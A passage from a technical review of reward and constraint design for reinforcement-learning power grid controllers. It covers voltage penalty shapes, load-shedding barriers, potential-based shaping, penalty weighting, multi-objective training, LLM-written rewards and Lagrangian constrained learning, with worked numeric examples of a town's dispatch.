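The weight α is 0.1, and the paper calls l(v) a voltage barrier function. The distance from the nominal voltage, in per unit, is d = |v − 1|. The *L1* shape is d, and the *L2* shape is d². The *bowl* shape uses different formulas inside and outside the limit, d = 0.05. Outside it, the penalty is 2d − 0.095. Inside it, the penalty is 0.04 minus 0.01 times the density of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives a shallow curve that is lowest at the nominal voltage.

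| Deviation d | L1 | L2 | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.0004 | 0.0009 |
| 0.05 (the limit) | 0.050 | 0.0025 | 0.0048 |
| 0.08 | 0.080 | 0.0064 | 0.065 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.0100 | 0.105 |

The bowl-shaped penalty has almost no jump at the limit, but its slope there rises from about 0.18 to 2. The agent therefore has little reason to use reactive power inside the permitted range, but is penalized heavily for each further deviation outside it.

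The team tested seven learning algorithms on networks with 33, 141 and 322 buses, which had 6, 22 and 38 agents. They compared the penalties on power losses and on the share of time steps with all voltages in range, using the median over the algorithms. On the 33- and 141-bus networks, L1 kept voltages in range most often, but on the 141-bus network it also caused the highest losses. The bowl kept voltages in range nearly as often, with low losses on both networks. L2 kept voltages in range least often on these two networks, but it did best on both measures on the 322-bus network. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that L2's gentler slope makes it easier for many agents to adapt to each other, though they did not test this.

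The comparison also changes the penalty's scale along with its shape. At the limit, the L1 penalty is 20 times the L2 penalty, but α stayed at 0.1 throughout. Reactive power therefore counted for much more relative to voltage under L2, and part of the difference in results may come from that weight. A set of agents trained with the bowl kept voltages in range in the team's one-day tests, but even they did not significantly outperform *droop control*, an existing fixed rule that sets each inverter's reactive power from its local voltage.

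### Load shedding after a fault

Voltage can stay too low after a short circuit has cleared. Conventional relays then disconnect customers in steps wherever voltage is below a threshold, but the relays do not coordinate, so they can disconnect more load than necessary. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States used reinforcement learning to train controllers for this problem. Huang and co-workers began with deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, and replaced it in 2020 with a random search over policies.

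Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*, give the reward from that 2020 version. It follows a recovery curve that requires voltage to return to 0.8 per unit within 0.33 seconds after the fault clears, to 0.9 within 0.5 seconds and to 0.95 within 1.5 seconds:

r = c₁ Σ min(Vᵢ − V_bound(t), 0) − c₂ Σ ΔPⱼ − c₃ u

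V_bound(t) is the required voltage at time t, ΔPⱼ is the load that the agent sheds at bus j, and u penalizes attempts to shed load where none is left. If a voltage is still below 0.95 more than 4 seconds after the fault clears, the reward is −1,000 instead.

The penalty for a given voltage therefore depends on when it occurs. A bus at 0.85 per unit incurs no penalty 0.4 seconds after the fault clears. The same voltage is 0.05 below the curve after 1 second and 0.10 below after 2 seconds, and after 4 seconds it triggers the −1,000 penalty. Above the curve the voltage term is zero, so the agent has no reason to shed load for extra margin, but it also gets no warning as a voltage approaches the bound.

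Vu and colleagues add that warning with a barrier:

R = r − c₄ Σ 1 / (Vᵢ − V_bound(t))²

A voltage 0.10 above the bound adds 100 to the sum, one 0.05 above adds 400, and one 0.01 above adds 10,000. The argument is that learning raises the expected reward, so the reward cannot fall towards minus infinity, and voltages will therefore almost surely not violate the bounds.

This conclusion does not follow from the formula, because the squared distance is the same for voltages equally far above and below the bound. With a bound of 0.95, voltages of 0.96 and 0.94 both add 10,000, while a much worse voltage of 0.85 adds only 100. A finite reward means only that the voltage is never exactly at the bound, so it could still be below it. The simulation advances in steps, and the bound jumps from 0.9 to 0.95, so a voltage can end up below the bound without ever equaling it. The original reward still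 penalizes low voltage, but whether that penalty outweighs the barrier depends on the weights. A safer version would apply the barrier only above the bound and cap it at a fixed value. Below the bound, the penalty would be that value plus an amount that grows as the voltage falls.

The barrier improved recovery in the published tests, which used a standard 39-bus model and nine training scenarios. After a fault at bus 4, three of the four monitored buses missed the 0.5-second requirement under the earlier controller, and two missed the 1.5-second one. With the barrier, all four recovered in time. The barrier also improved recovery after a fault at bus 7, which was not in the training set. However, Vu and colleagues compare voltage curves but not the amount of load shed, so the faster recovery may have come from disconnecting more customers.

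Other work from the same period tried to avoid tuning the weights by hand. *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yue and Wang, 2021) builds the recovery curve into both the observation and the reward. Zhang, Yue and Wang claim that this reward needs no coefficient tuning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency LoadShedding of Power Systems* (2020), an earlier paper from the Pacific Northwest group, treats the curve as a constraint and adjusts a multiplier on violations during training. Vu and colleagues present the barrier as simpler because it does not need that adjustment.

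### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

The penalties above change what the agent should do, and a designer may want that. Sometimes, though, the designer only wants to speed up learning, for instance by giving early credit for relieving a line when the real payoff, a blackout avoided, comes hours later. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) which hints are safe to add. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state, and adds this term to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

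F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding this term does not change which policies are optimal, because the discounted terms cancel along an episode and leave only −Φ of the starting state, which the agent's actions cannot change. For any added term that does not have this form, one can construct a task in which it changes the best policy.

For a grid, the potential could be Φ = −ρ_max, so that states with lower loading have a higher potential. With γ = 0.99, an agent that lowers ρ_max from 1.1 to 0.9 receives a reward of 1.1 − 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.209. If its next action raises ρ_max back to 1.1, it receives 0.9 − 0.99 × 1.1 = −0.189. The discounted total is 0.022, the same as if the agent had stayed at 1.1 for both steps. A bonus of 0.2 for each relieved overload, with no penalty when the overload returns, would reward the agent for repeatedly creating and relieving overloads.

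The theorem does not cover most of the common grid bonuses. The margin, worst-line and energy-loss rewards depend on the condition of the grid at each step rather than a change in it. A fixed reward for each step survived is also excluded, because it stops when the episode ends. So are penalties for illegal actions and bonuses for doing nothing, because they depend on the action itself. These terms may still be useful, but the designer has to justify them as part of the goal.

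Designers can often convert such a bonus to potential-based shaping. One 2020 agent in the survey by van der Sar and colleagues received a reward at every step for keeping the grid close to its reference topology, in which all equipment in each substation is on one busbar. That reward discourages a useful split for as long as the split lasts. If the designer instead makes Φ the negative of the distance from the reference topology, the agent receives a penalty when it leaves that arrangement and a reward when it returns, and the shaping does not change the best policy.

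Two details of grid simulators can break the guarantee. The potential must be zero once an episode has ended, including after a blackout. If the designer gives the blackout state a potential of −10, this adds an extra penalty for blackouts, and the shaping is no longer neutral. With an activation threshold, many steps can also pass between two decisions. If k steps pass, the shaping term must be γᵏΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for the potentials to cancel.

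The theorem covers only the best policy, which an agent with limited training may never find. A good potential can help the agent reach a better policy in the available time, while a misleading one can slow learning. With Φ = −ρ_max, for example, the agent gets immediate credit for any switching action that relieves the most heavily loaded line, even if that action blocks a better arrangement later. With enough training, the later rewards correct this.

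## Setting the weights between safety and cost

The shape of a penalty determines how the agent treats a single limit. The designer must also combine all the penalties with the cost of running the grid, usually in a weighted sum. Wolgast and Nieße (2024), in *Learning the Optimal Power Flow*, give the common form:

R = −J − Σ α_c v_c

J is the operating cost, v_c is the size of the violation of limit c, and α_c is the penalty weight for that limit. The weight α_c sets how much extra cost the agent should accept to reduce v_c by one unit.

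### Bringing the terms to a common scale

The effect of a weight depends on the units of the term it multiplies. If cost varies between €3,000 and €9,000 an hour and line loading ρ between 0.5 and 1.5, then with both weights at 1, removing a 50% overload counts as much as saving 50 cents an hour. Shamseldein's frequency controller had this problem. Readers also can't tell from published weights which goal dominates unless they know how much each term typically varies. One 2020 topology agent in the survey by van der Sar and colleagues weights operating cost at 30, near-overloads at 200, distance from the reference topology at 20 and spare line capacity at 3. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) uses 0.9 for voltage violations and 0.1 for line loading.

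One remedy is to express every term in money, which forces the designer to put a price on each kind of violation. Another is to divide each term by its standard deviation over a sample of simulated hours. Suppose the standard deviations are €1,500 for cost and 15 MW for overload. With equal weights, a 15 MW overload lasting one hour then counts as much as €1,500, or €100 per MWh. The designer did not choose this price, which depends on the sample. If the designer adds stormy scenarios and the standard deviation of the overload doubles, the price falls to €50 per MWh, although overloads are just as dangerous. The designer should therefore convert the scaled weights back into euros per unit and check whether they are reasonable.

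### A town with two sources of power

A town needs 150 MW. Remote power costs €20 per MWh and arrives over a line with a limit of 100 MW. A local plant supplies power at €60 per MWh. If the agent takes x MW from the remote source, the cost of one hour in euros is

20x + 60(150 − x) = 9,000 − 40x

Each megawatt the agent shifts from the local plant to the line saves €40. The cheapest dispatch within the line's limit takes 100 MW from the remote source and 50 MW from the local plant, and costs €5,000. Taking all 150 MW over the line would cost €3,000 but overload it by 50 MW.

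With a linear penalty of €30 per MWh of overload, the overloaded dispatch costs 3,000 + 50 × 30 = €4,500 in total. That is less than the €5,000 cost of staying within the limit, so the best policy overloads the line by the full 50 MW. At €50 per MWh the total is €5,500, and the best policy stays within the limit. The best policy switches abruptly from the full overload to none as the penalty rises past €40 per MWh.

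A quadratic penalty w(x − 100)² again leaves some overload at any weight. The agent stops where 40 = 2w(x − 100), so the remaining overload is 20/w MW. A weight of 1 leaves 20 MW, and a weight of 20 leaves 1 MW. (For weights below 0.4 the overload stays at 50 MW, because the town needs no more power.)

If fuel becomes scarce and local power rises to €300, each megawatt on the line saves €280, and the linear threshold rises from €40 to €280. The €50 penalty that kept the line within its limit is now too low, so the 50 MW overload is optimal again. One fixed weight therefore cannot suit every hour, because a weight high enough for the most expensive hour is at least seven times what an ordinary hour needs. Some algorithms adjust the weight during training, but they too usually end with a single value for all hours.

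The threshold also differs between lines. In a meshed grid, moving 1 MW of generation might reduce the flow on an overloaded line by only 0.25 MW. The agent then has to move 4 MW, at €40 per MW, to remove 1 MW of overload, so the threshold is €160. Engineers call this threshold the line's shadow price, and optimal power flow solvers calculate it for every line that is at its limit. A designer can run a solver over a year of past data to see how much the thresholds vary.

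Even a weight above the threshold may be too low, because an agent cannot control flows exactly. Suppose small changes in demand move the flow up to 5 MW above or below the agent's target, with every value in that range equally likely. A higher target saves €40 per megawatt, but it adds the penalty w whenever the flow ends up above the limit. The best target balances the two, so that

40 = w × (share of hours with an overload)

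| Linear penalty (€ per MWh of overload) | Best target for the line | Hours with an overload |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 103 MW | 80% |
| 400 | 96 MW | 10% |
| 4,000 | 95.1 MW | 1% |

The €50 penalty removes the overload when the agent controls the flow perfectly, but leaves the line overloaded in 80% of hours when its control is imperfect. Reducing that to 1% requires a penalty 100 times the threshold.

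### Why very large weights harm training

Using a very large penalty weight to try to avoid these problems makes cost differences hard for the agent to detect, because it learns from estimates. At a weight of €4,000 per MWh, an overload of 50 MW lowers the reward by €200,000 an hour. Dispatches within the limit cost between €5,000 with the line full and €9,000 with the line empty, a range of €4,000. A 2% error in the neural network's predicted return for the overloaded state would be as large as this whole range.

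The problem is worst early in training, when the agent acts almost at random and often overloads lines. Most of the network's capacity then goes to fitting large penalties. Dividing the whole reward by a constant does not help, because it shrinks the cost differences by the same factor. The agent may settle on a policy that leaves the line nearly empty, which is safe but expensive. Since it no longer visits states near the limit, it collects little evidence that it could use more of the line. Wolgast and Nieße describe the same dilemma. If the penalties are too high, the agent neglects cost, and if they are too low, it may accept small violations to save money.

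### The replacement reward

Instead of adding cost and penalties together, the designer can give credit for low cost only when all limits hold. Wolgast and Nieße call this the *replacement* method:

R = k − J if all limits hold, and R = −P otherwise

P is the weighted sum of violations, and the constant k should be large enough that every safe state earns a higher reward than every unsafe one. In the town, the most expensive safe dispatch costs €9,000, so the designer might set k to 9,000, which gives safe dispatches a reward between 0 and 4,000 and any overload a negative reward. Even a penalty of €1 per MWh now makes the safe dispatch optimal, because the reward no longer includes the savings from an overload.

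But k depends on prices, just as the penalty weight did. When local power costs €300 per MWh, the cheapest safe dispatch costs €17,000 and gets a reward of −8,000. With a penalty of €50 per MWh, the 50 MW overload gets −2,500, so the agent would choose it. To rank every safe dispatch above every overload at that price, k has to be 45,000. In an ordinary hour, the best safe dispatch then gets a reward of 40,000, and the reward drops by that amount as soon as the line exceeds its limit. This drop is ten times the range of safe costs in that hour, so the agent again has trouble learning to save money.

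The replacement reward also gives the agent less information. On a grid with hundreds of limits, a slight violation of any one removes the cost term, so an agent that rarely satisfies all the limits at once learns almost nothing about cost.

### Two tasks, two winners

Wolgast and Nieße published the first systematic comparison of the two rewards for optimal power flow. They used two tasks in which an agent sets all generators in a single step and then receives its reward. They trained the agents in both tasks with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a common algorithm for continuous actions, and repeated each design ten times.

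Before training, the researchers applied 1,000 random actions to random grid states and measured the correlation between cost and limit violations. In voltage control it was +0.78, so actions that broke fewer limits also tended to cost less. In economic dispatch it was −0.42, so safer actions tended to cost more.

| | Voltage control | Economic dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 59 buses, 5 generators | 372 buses, 42 generators |
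| Cost to minimise | Energy losses and reactive power | Active power |
| Correlation of cost and violations | +0.78 | −0.42 |
| Better reward | Weighted sum with high penalties | Replacement with an average k |

Wolgast and Nieße tested two versions of each reward. For the weighted sum, they used a base penalty factor (500 in voltage control, 10,000 in economic dispatch) and one ten times higher. For the replacement reward, they set k to either the average or the highest cost among 1,000 random samples. They then measured the share of test cases with any violation and, for the remaining cases, how far the cost was from a conventional solver's optimum.

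In both tasks, the weighted sum with the base penalty came closest to the optimal cost but broke limits most often. The replacement reward with the highest k broke limits least often in most runs but did worst on cost. It was also unstable, and in economic dispatch two of its ten runs ended with violations in 26% and 69% of test cases.

The other two versions ranked differently across the tasks. In voltage control, the weighted sum with the higher penalty beat the replacement reward with the average k on both measures. In economic dispatch, the two were almost equal on safety, with violations in 0.126% and 0.097% of cases, but the replacement reward achieved lower costs and more consistent results. Wolgast and Nieße attribute this to the correlations between cost and safety. They argue that the weighted sum gives the agent more information without a drawback when cost and safety improve together,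 but that the replacement reward stops the agent from sacrificing one for the other when they conflict.

This explanation is plausible, but the two tasks aren't enough to confirm it because they also differ in grid size, number of actions and training time. Wolgast and Nieße recommend testing both rewards, starting with the weighted sum. A designer can first measure the correlation by sampling random actions, which takes little time compared with training.

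### An automated search over reward designs

The two rewards are extremes, and a designer can also choose something in between. Wolgast and Nieße (2025), in *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design*, let an optimisation algorithm search the whole range. Their reward has a cost part and a penalty part:

R = (1 − β) × cost part + β × penalty part

| | All limits hold | Any limit violated |
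|---|---|---|
| Cost part | −J | −ψJ |
| Penalty part | r_valid | −P − r_invalid |

The cost term J and the penalty term P are normalised first. The penalty weight β ranges from 0.01 to 0.99, and ψ, between 0 and 1, sets how much cost still counts when the grid breaks a limit. With ψ = 1 and no extra terms, the formula is a weighted sum. With ψ = 0 and a positive r_valid or r_invalid, it is a replacement reward. A fifth setting determines whether J includes the whole cost or only the change from the cost before the agent acted. In a one-step task with a plain weighted sum, subtracting the earlier cost does not change which action is best and only removes differences in reward that the agent did not cause, such as higher costs when demand is high.

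The search covered 15 design variables. Five shaped the reward, three set the mix of realistic and random training data, five determined which measurements the agent saw, one set the number of steps per episode, and one set how the agent's outputs translated into generator settings. Early tests with several steps per episode went so badly that Wolgast and Nieße fixed this number at one.

The experiments covered five tasks: voltage control, economic dispatch, load shedding, a reactive power market, and maximising renewable output. For each task, the algorithm tried 100 reward designs and trained three DDPG agents per design for 40,000 steps, making 1,500 training runs across the five tasks. It measured violations and cost error and used the results to propose further designs.

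With two measures, the search produces a trade-off curve, or *Pareto front*, rather than a single best design. A design is on the curve if every design that beats it on one measure does worse on the other. Wolgast and Nieße compared these curves with the manual design from their 2024 study, which they trained with five penalty weights from 0.1 to 0.9.

In economic dispatch, the automated designs beat every version of the manual one on both measures. In voltage control they were better by several standard deviations, and in the other tasks they were at least as good. In load shedding, all five manual versions had low cost error but many violations, almost regardless of the penalty weight. The safest automated designs did 7% better at satisfying limits than the conventional solver. Wolgast and Nieße attribute this gap mainly to the training data, because the safer designs included more randomly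 generated grid states. If an agent keeps breaking limits at every penalty weight, the designer should therefore look for a cause outside the reward.

To find out which settings mattered, they compared the designs on the trade-off curve with all others. They also compared the best 20% with the remaining 80% on safety, on cost and on the two combined. Over all five tasks, only two to five of the 15 variables made a statistically significant difference. For the reward, the main findings were:

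- A high penalty weight improved safety and worsened cost.
- Counting only the change in cost improved results on almost every criterion.
- In load shedding, a small r_valid went with lower cost, and a high penalty weight with fewer violations.

They drew no general conclusion about ψ, the setting that moves the reward between the weighted sum and replacement. They chose the designs for further testing by combining the five best trials in each of two tasks. This gave ψ = 0.8 and β = 0.54 for economic dispatch, and ψ = 0.47 and β = 0.16 for voltage control, so both designs lie between the two extremes.

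These statistics warrant some caution. Testing 15 variables on four criteria makes 60 tests, of which about three would reach significance by chance at the 5% level. The tests also assume that the trials were independent, which they were not, because the algorithm based new designs on earlier successful ones. The benefit of counting only the change in cost is more convincing because it appeared on several criteria and has a clear explanation.

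Wolgast and Nieße then retrained the two combined designs for 500,000 steps, with ten runs each, and tested them on new data. With DDPG, both designs again beat the manual one on both measures. With soft actor-critic, the economic dispatch agent satisfied almost every limit but had the highest cost error of the four combinations of design and algorithm. In voltage control, several soft actor-critic runs performed much worse than the rest. A designer who changes the learning algorithm should therefore check the weights again.

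### A set of policies to choose from

Designers usually fix the weights before training, when they do not yet know what trade-offs each choice will bring. In *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, the agent receives a separate reward for each goal, and the algorithm trains several policies with different weights. Operators can then compare how the trained policies behave before choosing one.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues, 2025) trains a set of policies to balance three goals: spare capacity on the lines, few substations away from the reference topology, and few switching actions. The algorithm first trains one policy for each goal alone. It then calculates the weights at which the best available policy changes from one to another, and trains the next policy at the weights where the possible improvement is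 largest. Each policy in the final set is the best one found for some combination of weights.

The goals conflicted in the resulting set of policies. Staying close to the reference topology often left less spare capacity on the lines. Switching less often could also keep the grid away from its reference topology for longer, because the agent did not switch back. The calculated weights captured these trade-offs better than random ones, with an average distance of 0.84 from the best known set of policies, compared with 2.22 for random weights.

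Lautenbacher and colleagues also compared how long the simulated grid stayed in operation with the best policy from each set and with a policy trained only on spare line capacity:

| Random line outages | Best policy from the set | Line capacity only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Up to two a day | 97.7% | 58.6% |
| Up to four a day | 90.3% | 66.5% |

The differences are large, but the comparison favours the set of policies because Lautenbacher and colleagues picked its best policy by survival time, the measure they report, while the other method had only one policy per run. They used a grid with only five substations and two week-long test scenarios. Survival was higher with up to two outages a day than with none, which suggests that chance affected the results considerably. The study shows that operators can get a useful choice of policies, but it provides weaker evidence that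 multi-objective training makes a policy more robust.

### Trade-offs that no weight can reach

Trying every possible weight still does not find every reasonable trade-off. Return to the town, with local power at €60, and add a charge of €300 whenever the local plant runs. Three of the possible plans are:

| Plan | Local power | Overload | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 MW | 50 MW | €3,000 |
| B | 30 MW | 20 MW | €4,500 |
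| C | 50 MW | 0 MW | €5,300 |

Plan B could be the right choice if the line has an emergency rating of 120 MW for that hour. Neither A nor C beats it on both overload and cost. But with a linear penalty, B is better than A only if the weight is above €50 per MWh, since B costs €1,500 more and avoids 30 MW of overload. It is better than C only if the weight is below €40, since it saves €800 and accepts 20 MW more overload. No weight meets both conditions, so the best plan changes directly from A to C as the weight rises past €46.

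B lies above the straight line between A and C when cost is plotted against overload. A weighted sum can only find plans on or below such lines, which together form the *convex hull* of the trade-off curve. Choices that come in steps, such as starting a plant or switching a line, often produce plans above the hull. The algorithm of Lautenbacher and colleagues has the same restriction because it trains each policy on a weighted sum.

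Alternating between plans does not solve the problem when the limit is there for safety. An agent that chose A in 40% of hours and C in the rest would average 20 MW of overload at €4,380, slightly less than the cost of B. But whenever it chose A, the line would carry 150 MW, far above its emergency rating. To get plan B, the designer has to change the form of the reward. If the penalty applies only above 120 MW, at €100 per MWh, A costs €6,000 in total, B €4,500 and C €5,300, so B is best.

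Another way is to fix one goal at each possible value and optimise the other. El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control*, using data from TenneT, a European transmission operator. They trained an agent with fixed weights to recommend a topology for each hour of the next day. A planning program then decided when to apply these recommendations. For each possible number of topology changes in the day, it looked for the plan with the lowest maximum loading after the loss of any single line. The operator receives a list of plans, from few changes to many, and does not have to set a weight between switching and loading. The list can include plans like B, although the fixed weights used in training still influence which topologies the agent recommends.

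The grid model had 1,659 substations and 1,338 lines, far more than most test grids. A day counted as solved if at least one plan kept all lines within their limits after any single outage. The method solved all 31 test days from the same period as the training data, and more than 75% of 181 later days. It solved more of the later days than a set of fixed topologies from expert operators, and produced a day's plans in four to seven minutes. However, the simulator used a linear approximation of the power flow, which leaves out voltage limits.

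### Language models as reward designers

Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to write reward functions as code. The best-known method, Eureka, gives the model the simulator's code and a task description, trains agents with the rewards it proposes, and returns the results so the model can improve the rewards. According to *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 robotics tasks. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka cannot determine what good performance is. Success rate is a simple measure for a robot that has to open a door, but a grid designer must still choose the weights that determine how to score a policy that saves money and causes more overloads.

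*RL2* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write penalties for voltage and line loading on distribution grids with 33 and 69 buses. The operator fixes the weight on cost, and the language model sets the penalty weights in the code it writes. After each round of training, the language model receives the agent's cost and violations on a typical day, plus a label of "good" or "bad" based on the number of violations. A person chooses the threshold for that label.

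The model's first penalties correctly increased with the size of a violation but were too weak. The agents came close to the lowest possible cost but often broke voltage limits, and on the larger grid violations increased during training. Over several rounds, the model tried other penalty shapes, settled on one and adjusted its parameters. In the example Yang and colleagues show, the final form was a piecewise polynomial. The final penalties greatly reduced violations on both grids for a small increase in cost.

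Each proposal requires a full training run, so the number of attempts matters. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, gave a language-model agent a complete record of earlier attempts, including scores, error messages and a training curve for every term in each reward. The agent decides which records to read and what to try next, but it cannot run or change the evaluation. Grid2Op was one of four test areas. With the same number of attempts, the agent's power-grid score was 192.8% above the average for five other automated methods that also used language models. This figure would look large if the other methods scored close to zero, and it does not show that the resulting controller would meet an operator's standards.

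The reward can also include a score from a language model. In *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a model to score some of the agent's control steps against operating rules written in plain language. They added this score, with its own weight, to a conventional reward for cost and violations. Between queries, the agent kept receiving the most recent score, even though its actions had changed. In another version, a human expert reviewed doubtful scores and corrected them or the scoring rules.

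| Grid | Reward | Average cost | Limits violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 buses | Conventional | 577 | 7.41% |
| 30 buses | With model scores | 555 | 4.26% |
| 30 buses | With expert corrections | 613 | 2.53% |
| 118 buses | Conventional | 212,000 | 9.61% |
| 118 buses | With model scores | 142,000 | 9.33% |
| 118 buses | With expert corrections | 178,000 | 8.29% |

On the smaller grid, the model's scores reduced both cost and violations, and expert corrections reduced violations further but raised the cost. On the larger grid, the scores lowered the cost but barely changed the violation rate. These results come from one random seed and ten test episodes, so the ranking of the methods could change with other training runs.

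None of these agents was close to safe. The 30-bus grid has roughly 80 limits of the kinds checked, so a violation rate of 2.53% means about two violations per hourly step. Tu and colleagues did not test the simplest alternative, raising the penalty weights in the conventional reward. On the smaller grid, the agent with expert corrections broke fewer limits than the conventional one at a 6% higher cost, and a higher penalty weight might have achieved the same without a language model.

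## Treating safety as a constraint rather than a penalty

An operator may not know what a megawatt-hour of overload is worth in euros, but may still be able to say how much overload is acceptable. A *constrained Markov decision process* lets the designer state that amount directly. The agent still receives a reward, but the reward covers only performance, such as operating cost. Each safety concern gets its own number, called a *safety cost*, and a threshold for the total. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, a set of test tasks for power system control, write the problem as:

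maximise J_r(π), subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ for every constraint i

J_r is the expected return of the policy π, Jᵢ is the expected total of safety cost i over an episode, and bᵢ is the threshold for Jᵢ. The simulator reports rewards and safety costs separately, so violations are visible even when operating cost is low.

### How training sets the multiplier

Most algorithms for this problem turn it back into a weighted sum, called the Lagrangian:

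L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − Σ λᵢ (Jᵢ(π) − bᵢ)

The *Lagrange multiplier* λᵢ acts as the penalty weight for constraint i, but training adjusts it. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent runs a batch of episodes, and the algorithm records the reward and each safety cost.
2. The algorithm changes the policy to increase the reward minus λᵢ times each safety cost.
3. It updates each multiplier with the rule λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η (Jᵢ − bᵢ)), where η is a step size.

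If the agent exceeds a threshold, the penalty weight rises. If it stays below the threshold, the weight falls, but never below zero.

The town in the previous section needs 150 MW and has a 100 MW line to a source that is €40 per MWh cheaper than the local plant. The best policy overloads the line by 50 MW when the penalty is below €40, and not at all when it is above. Suppose the designer allows an average overload of 10 MW and sets η to 0.15. The multiplier starts at 0 and rises by 0.15 × (50 − 10) = 6 after each round, reaching 42 after seven. The overload then stops, and the multiplier falls by 1.5 per round to 40.5 and then 39, where the 50 MW overload returns. From then on, the agent overloads the line in one round out of five.

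Averaged over these rounds, the overload is exactly 10 MW. But each policy produces an overload of either 50 MW or nothing, so the designer gets one of these when training stops. A steady flow of 110 MW would also satisfy the constraint at the same average cost. The update rule cannot select that flow, because at a multiplier of exactly 40 every flow between 100 and 150 MW gets the same score. A smaller η keeps the multiplier closer to 40, but the overload still jumps between 0 and 50 MW. Neural networks change more gradually than this idealised agent, though they can still oscillate. The designer should therefore save policies throughout training and test each one, instead of just keeping the last.

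With a threshold of zero, this rule can raise the multiplier but never lower it, because the total overload can't be negative. With perfect control, the multiplier would rise in steps of 7.5 and stop at 45, the first value above 40. But if changes in demand move the flow by up to 5 MW, some overload remains at any finite weight, as the earlier example showed. The multiplier then keeps growing, which causes the same training difficulties as very large penalties.

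The agent also chooses when to use its allowance. If local power costs €300 in one hour out of five, the price gap in that hour rises to €280. With any multiplier between 40 and 280, the agent respects the limit in ordinary hours and overloads the line by 50 MW in the expensive ones. The average overload is again 10 MW, so the multiplier stops changing. This is the cheapest way to meet the constraint, but every overload happens when local power is scarce and the grid may have the fewest alternatives.

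### What the designer still has to choose

A constraint removes the need to choose a penalty weight, but the designer still has to define the safety cost, its threshold and the period it covers. The transmission task in PowerZooJax adds up the megawatts above each line's limit, while RL2Grid counts overloaded lines and so ignores the size of each overload.

Like the cumulative limits described earlier, an allowance of 12 overloaded five-minute steps a month, about 0.15% of the time, treats one continuous hour of overload the same as 12 isolated steps. RL2Grid disconnects a line that stays overloaded for more than two steps, so only the continuous overload would trip the line. To prevent this, the designer could add a second safety cost, with a threshold of zero, that counts only overloads lasting two steps in a row.

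Discounting can make a threshold impossible to exceed. Marchesini and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.9 for RL2Grid. At that value, a line that is overloaded on every step has a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which never exceeds 10. A threshold of 12 on the discounted total would allow the line to stay overloaded all month. An allowance that operators express in minutes per month should apply to the undiscounted sum.

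The step size also needs tuning. Pan and colleagues used 0.005 for their transmission task and 0.00002 for a distribution task, a 250-fold difference. One of their other algorithms, Sauté PPO, has no multiplier to tune. It adds the remaining allowance to the agent's observation, so the agent can act more cautiously as the allowance runs out.

The thresholds have to be achievable. If no policy can meet one of them, its multiplier grows without limit and the agent neglects everything else. Before training starts, running a conventional solver on past data can show whether a threshold is realistic.

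### Every step, on average, or with high probability

The allowance above is a cumulative constraint. Pan and colleagues formulate an instantaneous constraint as a requirement that the probability of any violation be zero. In theory, a cumulative constraint with a threshold of zero is equivalent, because nonnegative costs can average zero only if they are always zero. Both benchmarks use this equivalence to train with ordinary Lagrangian methods. In practice, training only approaches the threshold, and a policy that almost meets it still causes violations.

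A *chance constraint* accepts a small probability δ of a violation:

P(ρ ≤ 1) ≥ 1 − δ

If demand moves the flow in the town's line by up to 5 MW either way, a constraint of δ = 10% leads to a target of 96 MW. A linear penalty needs a weight of €400 per MWh to produce the same target, and €2,800 when the price gap rises to €280. The chance constraint produces this target at both prices without a change in δ, which is its main advantage over a penalty.

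That target assumes the constraint applies to each hour separately. If it only limits the share of overloaded hours, the agent can do better by aiming for 95 MW in nine hours out of ten and 150 MW in the tenth. The line is still overloaded in 10% of hours, but it carries an average of 100.5 MW instead of 96, which saves another €180 an hour. Because the constraint limits how often overloads happen but not how large they are, the designer should also limit their size or use one of the tail-risk measures in the next section.

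The period a constraint covers also matters. If each five-minute step has a 1% chance of an overload and the steps are independent, only about 5.5% of days would pass without one. Real overloads tend to cluster, so more days would be free of them, but a designer who wants to limit the risk per day has to write the constraint for the whole day.

### Strict ordering of goals

*Lexicographic ordering* ranks the goals and uses a lower one only to choose between policies that are equal on all higher ones. A grid designer might rank continuous supply first, line limits second and cost third. No saving could then justify an overload. The replacement reward from the previous section approximates this ordering for two goals.

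Ranking objectives takes as much care as weighting them. If line limits ranked above supply, the agent would disconnect customers to remove an overload of 1 MW. If supply ranked first, line limits second and cost last, it would spend any amount of money to reduce a line's flow from 1.01 to 1.00 times its limit, even if the line could safely carry the higher flow for hours.

A learning agent estimates the value of each policy from samples, and two estimates are almost never exactly equal. Without some tolerance, the agent ranks policies by the top goal alone and ignores cost. The designer therefore has to specify how close two policies must be to count as equal, for example within 0.1% of the best survival rate. This tolerance is another threshold, and it determines how much safety the agent may give up for lower-priority goals.

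### RL2Grid's constrained agents

RL2Grid has two constrained versions of its topology tasks. The *load shedding and islanding* constraint (LSI) covers failures of supply:

C_LSI(t) = Lₜ + Iₜ

Lₜ is 1 if generation is below demand, and Iₜ is 1 if part of the grid has become separated from the rest. Otherwise they are 0. The *transmission line overload* constraint (TLO) covers line limits:

C_TLO(t) = Σ (O + D), summed over all lines

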